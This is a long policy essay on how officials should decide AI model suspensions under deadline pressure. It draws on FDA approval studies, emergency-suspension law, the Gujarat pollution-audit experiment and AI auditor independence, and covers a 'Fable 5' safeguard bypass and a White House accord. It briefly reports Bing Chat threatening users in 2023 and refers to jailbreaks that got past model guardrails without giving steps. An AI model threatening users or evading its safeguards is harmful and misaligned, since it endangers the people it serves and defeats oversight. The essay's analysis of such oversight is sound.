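Reputation can also be informative. An evaluator that has published its methods for years has given other specialists many chances to find mistakes, so if officials know of no serious ones, they have some evidence that its work is reliable. It also has more to lose from a careless report than an unknown team does. Goldman's point about vouching applies here too, because an official who has good grounds to trust a few experts can ask them about the others. Even the jurors in the PCB trial weren't being foolish, since a scientist's publications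 are better evidence than his appearance for someone who can't follow him at all.

In *The Consensus Rule*, the legal scholar Edward Cheng argues that courts should require juries to defer to the scientific community. He thinks a jury should decide whether the scientific community believes a drug causes a disease, rather than whether it does. Laypeople have a fair chance of judging correctly what the scientific community believes, because that is a factual question about what other people think.

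Cheng's rule of deferring to the specialists would suit a slow-moving question better than a new model. On 12 June the relevant community had no view of the Fable 5 bypass, because almost nobody outside Amazon, Anthropic and the government knew the details. It was closer to a common view on whether Mythos-class models were uniquely good at hacking, since the signatories of the open letter thought they weren't. The rule would have helped Anthropic on that general point, but officials would still have had to assess the bypass themselves.

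An organisation's reputation comes from its past work, but its access and time can change with each test. Even if SecureBio were the best biology evaluator in the world, it would still have had only four business days with Astra. An official can reasonably rely on reputation to judge whether a team is honest and competent, because learning this any other way takes years. But the official can ask the evaluator directly about access, time, the version tested and any overlap with other teams' methods, and a short email would answer most of these questions.

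## What does a short deadline do to a safety decision, and how can an error be corrected?

An official with only a few hours won't get answers to all of those questions. The best evidence on how haste affects safety decisions comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no time limit for reviewing new drugs until 1992. Congress then let the agency charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency promised to decide most applications by a target date. The target for ordinary drugs was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997. The target for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant advance on existing treatments, was six months. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

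### Last-minute drug approvals

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that the FDA approved many drugs just before the target date. They found that 14% of these drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA challenged the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the agency's own records were missing "a whole bunch". He put his raw data online with a 151-page memo. His corrected figures were 15% of the 88 drugs approved soon before their deadlines and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

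The gap remained, but it depends on few drugs. The percentages correspond to about 13 in the near-deadline group and 11 in the other. Chance would produce a gap that wide roughly 1% of the time or less. The argument over four or five labels mattered because, if Carpenter's team had wrongly counted just four of the 13, chance would produce the remaining gap about one time in ten.

In a larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found the same pattern. Under the six-month target, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly 12 times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before 1992. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before the target had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times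 the odds of a safety withdrawal. These odds are adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority status, and the company's experience.

Drugs that are hard to judge, rather than hurried staff, may explain much of this. The FDA may approve a plainly good drug early and argue about a doubtful one until the last week. The fairest comparison would be with drugs approved just after the deadline, which were presumably at least as hard to judge, but there are few of them because approvals drop so sharply at that point. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli redid the analysis with data they had cleaned and factors they thought Carpenter's team had left out, and found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also responded to the 2008 study, so he had a reason to defend his agency, but his objections concern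 data that others can check.

Evidence from other countries makes haste a more likely explanation. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, Europe and East Asia made 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months, although no official target falls then. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved in these busy periods had more reports of serious harm, including deaths, although they were no more novel than other drugs. Difficult drugs seem unlikely to become ready for a decision just before a national holiday. Reports of harm are a crude measure, since popular drugs attract more of them, but haste probably did make some of these decisions worse, though how much worse is uncertain.

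The FDA had months for each drug, while some AI evaluators get days. The drug studies also cover only approvals, so they can't show whether deadlines made the agency reject good drugs. Whether a rushed AI regulator is more likely to wrongly allow a model or wrongly block it probably depends on what happens if nobody decides. Under the voluntary American scheme, a developer can release its model when the access period ends, so unfinished testing favours release. On 12 June officials set the deadline themselves, and acting quickly made suspension more likely.

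Carpenter and colleagues suspect that deadlines harm the late stage of a drug review, when staff should be settling the label and the warnings to doctors. The equivalent for an AI order would be its terms, such as whom it covers and what would end it. Both caused problems in the Fable 5 case.

### The choice when time runs out

Sooner or later the official has to act on the available evidence. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from leaving a dangerous model available, and C the loss from suspending a safe one. Suspension has the lower expected loss if:

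p × L > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as:

p > C ÷ (L + C)

If L is five times C, the threshold for suspending the model is one in six, or about 17%. In the earlier example, an official who trusted only the famous evaluator put the probability of danger at 7% and would leave the model available. An official who used both reports put it at 36% and would suspend the model.

The official doesn't always have to settle which estimate is right. If L is less than about 1.8 times C, leaving the model available is the better choice under both estimates. If L is more than about 13 times C, suspension is better under both. The disagreement affects the decision only between those values, so a rough estimate of L relative to C may be more useful than further argument about the probability.

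L includes only the harm that a suspension would prevent. If an attacker could do the same damage with another model, suspending this one prevents very little. By testing weaker models, Anthropic in effect argued that L was small, while officials who feared the underlying Mythos-class model thought it was large. Neither side published an estimate of L, C or p.

### What the formula leaves out

Officials can also wait for a test before making a longer-term decision. Suppose that over 30 days a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm and suspending a safe one would do 20, with the harm spread evenly in both cases. Suppose also that a two-day test would show for certain whether the model was dangerous.

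| Choice | Expected loss if p = 7% | Expected loss if p = 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Leave available for 30 days, no test | 7.0 | 36.0 |
| Suspend for 30 days, no test | 18.6 | 12.8 |
| Leave available during the test, then decide | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Suspend during the test, then decide | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With either estimate, the better option with a test has an expected loss about 93% lower than the better option without one. Real tests are slower and less certain, so they would help less. Still, an official with one afternoon would probably do better to get a test started than to argue about whether the danger is 7% or 36%.

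The example assumes that harm is spread evenly over time, but an attacker who hears about a bypass may use it that night, and the victim can't get stolen data back. If all 100 units of harm would occur within the first two days, suspending the model during the test is the better choice whenever p exceeds about 1.3%. A two-day pause causes so little disruption that weak evidence can justify it, though the same evidence wouldn't justify a month's suspension.

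A suspension can do irreversible harm too. Security teams that were using Fable 5 to fix software flaws lost working days, and attackers could have found some of those flaws in the meantime. Whether a release is reversible depends on how people get the model. Anthropic was able to take Fable 5 offline within five hours of Lutnick's letter because it controlled the computers the model ran on. Nobody can recall the weights of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so officials should want better evidence before a developer publishes them.

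The formula also adds up losses regardless of who bears them. A dangerous model may harm strangers, such as the patients of a hospital under attack, while a mistaken suspension hurts the developer and its customers and may help its competitors. An American official might give little weight to losses at a British bank.

For officials themselves, the main consequence of an error is blame, and some errors bring more of it than others. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see a missed deadline at once, whereas the results of a poor decision may take years to appear. An AI official who has just received a warning from a major company is in a different position. Ignoring the warning before an attack would look terrible, and people would remember it longer than an unnecessary suspension.

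### How much evidence should officials need?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if regulators demand too much evidence before acting, they will systematically neglect some risks. One reason is that companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers also find some harms much easier to measure than others, and many of them have worked for or taken money from the companies that regulation would affect. Calls for more research can also delay action, as tobacco companies' did for decades.

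A clean record can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues write that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if each flight had an independent 28% chance of disaster, nine in a row would still succeed about 5% of the time.

On the other side, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors want a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, object to estimating the probability of catastrophe from future general AI because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. Their objection is much weaker for a bypass that someone can test next week. An official who refuses to estimate p for such a bypass still has to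 act as if p were above or below the threshold.

Accepting thin evidence also makes it easier to issue arbitrary orders. If one jailbreak is enough, officials can find grounds for an order against almost any developer and may choose their target for other reasons, such as a political quarrel or a competitor's complaint. A higher standard of proof would have made it easier to rule out Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon as a cause of the June order.

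The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, such as requirements to register models, report incidents and pay for outside assessments, because these produce the missing evidence.

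A suspension is clearly substantive, so their argument supports an order at noon on 12 June for Amazon to hand over its prompts and logs more than it supports the letter that made Anthropic's models unavailable that night. The line between procedure and substance isn't always clear, though. A rule that an outside evaluator must spend 20 working days on a model before it goes on sale looks procedural, but it also bans sales of the model during that time.

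Casper and colleagues also criticise Bommasani's group because five of its 17 members had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. Readers should know about those affiliations, but they don't make it more sensible to withdraw a product on thin evidence.

### Acting first and hearing the company afterwards

American courts have long allowed agencies to act before a hearing for a good enough reason. The leading case is *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical reports and his written reply. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing first.

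The Supreme Court disagreed and set out three factors for deciding how much procedure someone is due:

- how much the person stands to lose from the official action
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much additional procedure would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and burden of that additional procedure

The factors resemble the formula above, but they also include whether a better procedure would change the answer. Eldridge lost partly because the decision depended on doctors' reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable, and because he could have a full hearing later and collect back payments if he won. The Court accepted that this could take more than a year. It also found the error rate hard to determine, since the parties' reversal rates ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which cases they counted.

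A developer would have a stronger argument than Eldridge about the risk of error, because AI testing is less settled than medicine. It also wouldn't be compensated later for lost sales. But the government's interest would be much stronger if it feared an attack, and judges are cautious about second-guessing national security claims. A court might well excuse the lack of a hearing on 12 June but still ask why none was held afterwards.

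In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a 15-day suspension that New York had imposed on a harness-racing trainer after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The controls on Fable 5 lasted about as long, at 18 days. The Court held that the state could act on the test without hearing the trainer first. But the law was unconstitutional as applied to him because it didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, and he could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

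Aviation law sets exact deadlines for reviewing emergency suspensions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate immediately if it finds a safety emergency. The holder can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA. The board first decides only whether there is an emergency. If there isn't, the suspension is lifted while the board considers the rest of the case.

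The FDA has a similar power over drug trials. It can impose a "clinical hold", which delays a trial or stops one that has begun. A partial hold stops only part of a trial. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the agency must try to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a hold.

| | FAA emergency order | FDA clinical hold | Commerce is-informed letter |
|---|---|---|---|
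| Takes effect | At once | At once, by telephone if necessary | At once, orally if necessary |
| Written notice | The order itself | Explanation within 30 days | Confirmation within two working days |
| First review | Request within 48 hours; ruling on the emergency within five days of the request | FDA answers within 30 days of a complete reply from the company | No fixed date |
| Final decision | Within 60 days of the FAA notifying the board of the emergency | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
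| Who reviews | An independent board, then the courts | The FDA | Commerce, with limited access to the courts |

The FAA model protects the certificate holder better because someone outside the agency must rule by a set deadline. A clinical hold can last indefinitely if the FDA keeps finding the company's replies inadequate. But the FDA has to tell the company what is wrong, so the company at least knows what to fix.

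The FDA can also impose a hold because a company hasn't supplied enough information to assess the risk. This puts the burden on the party that has the data and gives it a reason to share them. The rule would make sense for a developer that won't show officials its test results. It could have been unfair in the case of Fable 5, because Amazon had much of the missing information about the bypass.

### Keeping a mistake small

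Since weak evidence can justify only a short pause, an emergency order should have an expiry date. Quick automated tests of a model take a few days, so a first order might last a week and lapse unless officials present new evidence. A longer order would need evidence from a fuller evaluation. Lutnick's letter had no public expiry date, so Anthropic had to negotiate an end to the order.

An expiry date is also a deadline, so officials may rush the renewal just as the FDA seems to have rushed some drug approvals. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs from busy periods get another review before final approval. Similarly, before an AI agency extends an emergency order, it could have staff who took no part in issuing the order review it.

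Officials should also choose the narrowest restriction that works. In the 30-day example, suppose that blocking one category of requests would prevent 80% of the harm from a dangerous model and, if the model were safe, would cause a loss of 2 units, compared with 20 for a suspension. Without any test, the expected loss from this restriction would be 3.3 units at a 7% probability of danger and 8.5 at 36%. Both are lower than the expected loss from either leaving the model alone or suspending it for the month. The restriction is the best of the three options whenever the probability of danger is between about 2% and 47%, so the official could act without deciding which evaluator to believe.

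A narrowly written restriction may still have broad effects. Lutnick's letter applied only to foreigners, yet Americans lost access too. Officials need to ask what the developer can switch off that day. Developers could make narrow restrictions easier to carry out by preparing partial shutdowns before release, for example by sending all security-related requests to an older model.

Staged release has a similar effect, because it limits the harm while people learn about the model. A developer can start with a small group of users it knows and trusts, then expand access in steps, with a decision at each step about whether to continue. Drug companies do this when they first test a drug on a few dozen volunteers. But the early stages may reveal little about deliberate misuse, because trusted users aren't trying to break the safeguards, and a small group will usually miss a rare failure. So evaluators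 still have to attack the model while access is limited.

An emergency order should set the date of a fuller hearing. The FAA's 60 days would be too long for many AI cases, since a developer could lose much of a model's commercial life and change its safeguards several times in that period. Two or three weeks would allow time for standard tests and a written reply. The hearing should go ahead even if the parties settle first. Otherwise a developer may offer concessions to get its product back, and officials will never find out whether their estimate of the danger was accurate.

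## Does it matter who chooses, pays and checks the evaluator?

Even if officials get two or three weeks for a fuller hearing, they will still rely on an evaluator's evidence, and at present the developer usually chooses and pays the evaluator. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years and limited each team to 15 factories a year. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

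Regulators, auditors and factory owners nevertheless agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and owners said that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, some auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years. They picked about half of the factories at random and changed four things:

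- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings in surprise visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

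Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution standard. Many of these readings were just below the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found more truthful reporting under the new rules. So the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The terms an AI evaluator works under may matter more than whether its staff are trustworthy, though much of the argument over METR is only about the staff.

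The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because every factory in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. If factories can still pick their auditors, an auditor benefits from a reputation for leniency even with backchecks. Higher pay without checks might just be extra profit for the auditor, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover a real test.

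They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. AI evaluators don't appear to be selling invented results for less than the cost of a test, so there is probably less false reporting to eliminate. An AI evaluator can also be short of time rather than money. SecureBio had four days with Astra, which may have limited its tests as much as low fees limited auditors' tests in Gujarat.

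### Bias without a motive to lie

Honest experts can also lean towards whoever hired them. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders, from the same files, on two standard risk assessment tools. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

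Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, an effect psychologists call adversarial allegiance. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that size, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time. Murrie's team assigned the experts to sides at random, so the gap can't be due to lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them. In real trials, lawyers do pick their experts, which would probably widen the gap.

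The effect was smaller on the tool that left less to the expert's judgement. By analogy, an evaluator's allegiance should matter little when the test is whether a model finds a hidden flag, and more when the evaluator has to decide whether a jailbreak is "narrow". In her review of Amazon's report, Moussouris described the researchers' prompts and concluded that the guardrails had held. An official could rely more on her description than on her conclusion, and should treat Amazon's own interpretation as cautiously as hers.

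### Two failures of private certification

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. European law required a private certifier to approve its quality system, and PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV checked documents and procedures rather than the implants, and it announced its visits, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French health officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits or test implants, but had to investigate if it had evidence of a problem. EU rules now require at least one surprise audit every five years.

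The people who checked Boeing's 737 MAX worked for Boeing. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees, who are supposed to act on its behalf. The aircraft had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA officials didn't know. MCAS contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Congressional investigators later obtained an internal Boeing survey of employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select for this work.

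TÜV was a separate company but saw too little of what PIP was doing. Boeing's engineers had much better access, but their careers depended on Boeing. AI companies' plans to embed outside evaluators are meant to combine independence with access, but the evaluators could still see too little or become too dependent on the company.

### What the American audit laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary, and the law doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

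SB 813 lets an auditor take payment from the company it assesses, at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an auditor is free of the company's control and manages its conflicts of interest. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons such as conflicts of interest or false statements in audit reports.

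The rule on payment prevents the most blatant abuse, but an auditor can still hope that a favourable report will bring another contract next year. The state would also struggle to notice a false report. Each recognised auditor must report once a year on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding, but SB 813 doesn't require it to send individual audits to the agency, or require anyone to repeat a sample of its tests. Gujarat certified auditors, limited how long they could work for a factory, and could remove them, but nearly a third of the readings were still false.

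The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. According to a legislative digest on CalMatters' site, which may describe a version before the final amendments, auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, or take on an audit if they have a financial or personal interest likely to affect their objectivity. They also can't retaliate against employees who report wrongdoing. Whistleblowers could partly make up for the lack of repeat tests, since a junior tester may know that a manager left out bad results.

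Illinois' SB 315 requires safety audits, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts with the federal government's voluntary approach. The requirement stops developers from avoiding scrutiny by declining an audit, but it also leads some to buy one only for the certificate. Independent selection of auditors and repeat tests therefore matter more under a law like Illinois' than under California's.

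### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page voluntary agreement has four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside evaluator and an independent committee of the company's board. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company promises to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls work as intended.

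The accord doesn't define "independent". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and that the companies will meet to develop standards themselves. The board committee receives the findings and is responsible for getting problems fixed, but the accord doesn't commit the company to publishing the findings or sending them to the government.

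Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two companies could both fulfil the accord with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to examine only a few safeguards, or might check safeguards it helped design, and customers could mistake a favourable report for approval of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent review of the evaluators. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from such rules, but the accord's text does leave the gap she describes.

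On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Four weeks is little time to find a firm, agree on what it may examine and check it for conflicts, so companies that already work with an evaluator will find it easiest to keep that one.

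### How Anthropic chose its evaluators

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who will watch models develop in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. These evaluators could answer many of the questions that a written report leaves open. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years to build up this kind of work.

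Anthropic pays Accenture directly but believes that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR was to use its own funds. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that independent evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture doesn't seem to meet the first condition, because it also promotes Anthropic's tools.

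A month later, Anthropic set out its own test in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), saying that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may pass the financial part because it is large enough to easily afford losing one client. But the loss could be harder for Faculty, the Accenture AI business that leads the project.

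METR doesn't have that problem, and it will publish the results of its risk assessments. But it still depends on Anthropic for access. To end that dependence, someone other than Anthropic would have to choose the evaluator and guarantee its access.

### Would developers shop for lenient certifiers?

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a more ambitious form of private oversight. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The government would check the regulators' results and withdraw the licences of those that failed.

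They argue that legislators don't know enough about AI to write detailed rules, and that any rules they wrote would soon be out of date. A private regulator can pay higher salaries and change its methods without waiting for a new law. SB 813 is a weak version of this idea, because the state would approve auditors but not require anyone to use one. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), which covers a January draft, names Fathom, an organisation that promotes private AI verification, as the bill's source.

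Critics object that developers will choose the most lenient firm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a certifier earns $1m a year from each client and will lose a client if it reports a serious problem. If it stays silent and the government finds out, it loses a licence worth $10m. Staying silent is more profitable if the chance of discovery is below 10%. If the government repeated 20% of the tests and those repeats always found the problem, silence would cost the certifier $2m on average, twice as much as losing the client. If the repeat tests caught only half the problems, reporting and staying silent would cost the same.

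Some evidence from outside pollution control supports this objection. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same company was wider when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would watch the results and remove lenient firms. This could work for common harms, but it would be slow for disasters. Suppose one certifier's clients together have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and another's have a 2% chance. The stricter certifier has about a 95% chance of five years without a serious accident, and the more lenient one about 90%. A government that looked only at accidents could hardly tell them apart, so it would also have to repeat some of the tests.

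It also matters how the government rewards the certifiers. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han model these markets mathematically and warn against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. Developers would behave better under close scrutiny, which would leave the most careful regulators with little to catch and little reason to improve. Bova and colleagues would prefer the government to pay regulators by default and withhold the reward when it finds a danger they should have detected. Their model is theoretical, but the Gujarat experiment tested a related idea on real auditors, who earned money for accurate readings whether the factory was clean or dirty.

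### How much should an audit establish?

An official also needs to know how far an auditor relied on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels (AALs) for this purpose. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, the auditor mostly assesses a particular system and takes much of the company's information on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the risks of the company as a whole.

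At AAL-3 and AAL-4 the auditor assumes even less, and at AAL-4 it could rule out any deception serious enough to change its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues don't think either level is technically or organisationally feasible yet. They recommend AAL-1 for leading AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack seems closer to AAL-1, because the team relied on OpenAI for transcripts and the starting date. With an AAL label on such a report, an official would know the findings could be wrong if the developer had withheld something.

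The levels describe how much an auditor can verify, so a developer could still choose a friendly firm for an AAL-2 audit. To address this, Brundage and colleagues separately call for auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. They also want standard contracts that stop developers from shopping around for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

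Their most substantial proposal is an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that inspects auditors of American public companies. The new body would set standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could do the same job as the backchecks in Gujarat if its inspectors also repeated tests, but if they only reviewed paperwork, they might miss a false result whose paperwork was in order, as TÜV did.

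### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

Accurate reports helped in Gujarat partly because the regulator acted on evidence of pollution. Its penalties ranged from warning letters to cutting off a factory's electricity. In AI, the developer usually decides what to do about a bad result.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examines how often companies respond to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, covering March 2023 to August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings and classified 211 as test results that revealed a possible safety hazard in a particular model or developer. Of these, 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

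They found no adequate public response for 154 of the 179, or 86%. To count as adequate, a response had to be a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to credit the finding publicly. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 hazards in some way, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may overstate how often companies ignored warnings, because a developer that quietly fixes a jailbreak counts as having done nothing. Developers may have good reason not to tell attackers what they fixed. Some companies may also have found the same problem themselves and credited their own staff. If half of the 154 cases counted as having no response were unannounced fixes, the share without a response would fall to 43%. The researchers also had to judge which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate.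 Casper favours stronger outside oversight and co-wrote the assurance-level proposal, so it would help if someone more sceptical recoded a sample.

Officials have much the same problem as the researchers, though, because neither can tell whether a developer has fixed a problem without announcing it or has done nothing. Requiring developers to answer each serious finding in writing, confidentially if necessary, would resolve much of this uncertainty with little extra work.

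### How the AI schemes compare with Gujarat

| | Gujarat's reform | California's laws | White House accord | Anthropic's embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The researchers, at random | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | Anthropic |
| Who pays | A central pool | The developer may, at market rates | Not specified | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR uses its own funds |
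| Link between pay and findings | Higher pay for accuracy in the second year | Pay can't depend on the result | Not specified | No terms announced |
| Repeat tests | Surprise checks of 20% of readings | None required | None required | None announced |
| Who learns the findings | The regulator and the factory | The client; the state gets yearly reports on the auditor's methods | A committee of the company's board | Anthropic, and the public through METR's reports |
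| Who can order a fix | The regulator | No new power to do so | The company | Anthropic |

None of the American schemes in the table includes random assignment of evaluators, central payment or routine repeat tests. The European Commission's power to appoint its own experts is closer to random assignment.

### Too few evaluators to go round

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and any certified team could take the standard pollution measurements in about a day per visit. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve member organisations, and they specialise in different things. Suppose three of them could test a model's abilities in biology. If one is busy and strict conflict-of-interest rules exclude another because it has just hired someone from the developer, only one candidate remains and random selection is impossible.

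Random assignment could still help with only three candidates, if all were qualified. A developer couldn't reward leniency with another contract, because it wouldn't control who came next. But the developer might get an evaluator that had never used its systems and needed weeks to learn them. Repeated visits helped the Hugging Face investigators, and a new team each time would lack some of what the last one had learned.

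Strict rules on recent ties to a developer would also exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems, which is why Uuk wanted Europe to delay such rules. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could form a consortium if none has all the necessary skills. An agency could then let a specialist with a conflict of interest explain the developer's systems while someone else ran the tests and wrote the conclusions.

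Repeat tests are probably the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. If a full evaluation takes 20 working days, repeating one in five would add an average of four working days per evaluation. A government institute could reduce this by rerunning only a random sample of the tasks. The developer would have to keep the tested version available, and neither the developer nor the evaluator should know in advance which tasks the institute will repeat.

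Comparing two teams' results is harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where both teams measured the same pollutants at the same outlet. If a second team testing an AI system uses better prompts and finds more, the first team may have been honest but less thorough. An agency should first repeat the first team's method exactly, to check whether its report is accurate. It can then try other methods to see what that team missed. Paying evaluators only for matching the second team's results would encourage everyone to use the same prompts.

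Better pay could also reduce the shortage. More auditors in Gujarat applied to join the new system than it had room for, probably in part because it paid well. A common fund supported by several AI developers could pay evaluators enough to hire and train new staff without making them dependent on a single client. The government would probably have to run the fund because of antitrust law. Crowell & Moring warn that even the accord's regular meetings on standards could raise antitrust concerns, and developers would take a bigger legal risk if they jointly set the pay of the people who test their models.

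## Which procedures for confronting rival experts could work on an AI timetable?

Better rules for choosing and paying evaluators would still leave some disputes between honest teams, and officials would need a way to resolve them. Loveless points out that Anthropic agreed the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and open process based on technical facts. She adds that export lawyers have spent decades working out who decides such questions for chips and encryption, but have barely begun to do so for models that change every week. Courts, drug regulators and scientists have tried many ways of confronting experts with each other. Most take months or years to complete, though some of their steps take only a day or two.

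### Showing the developer the evidence

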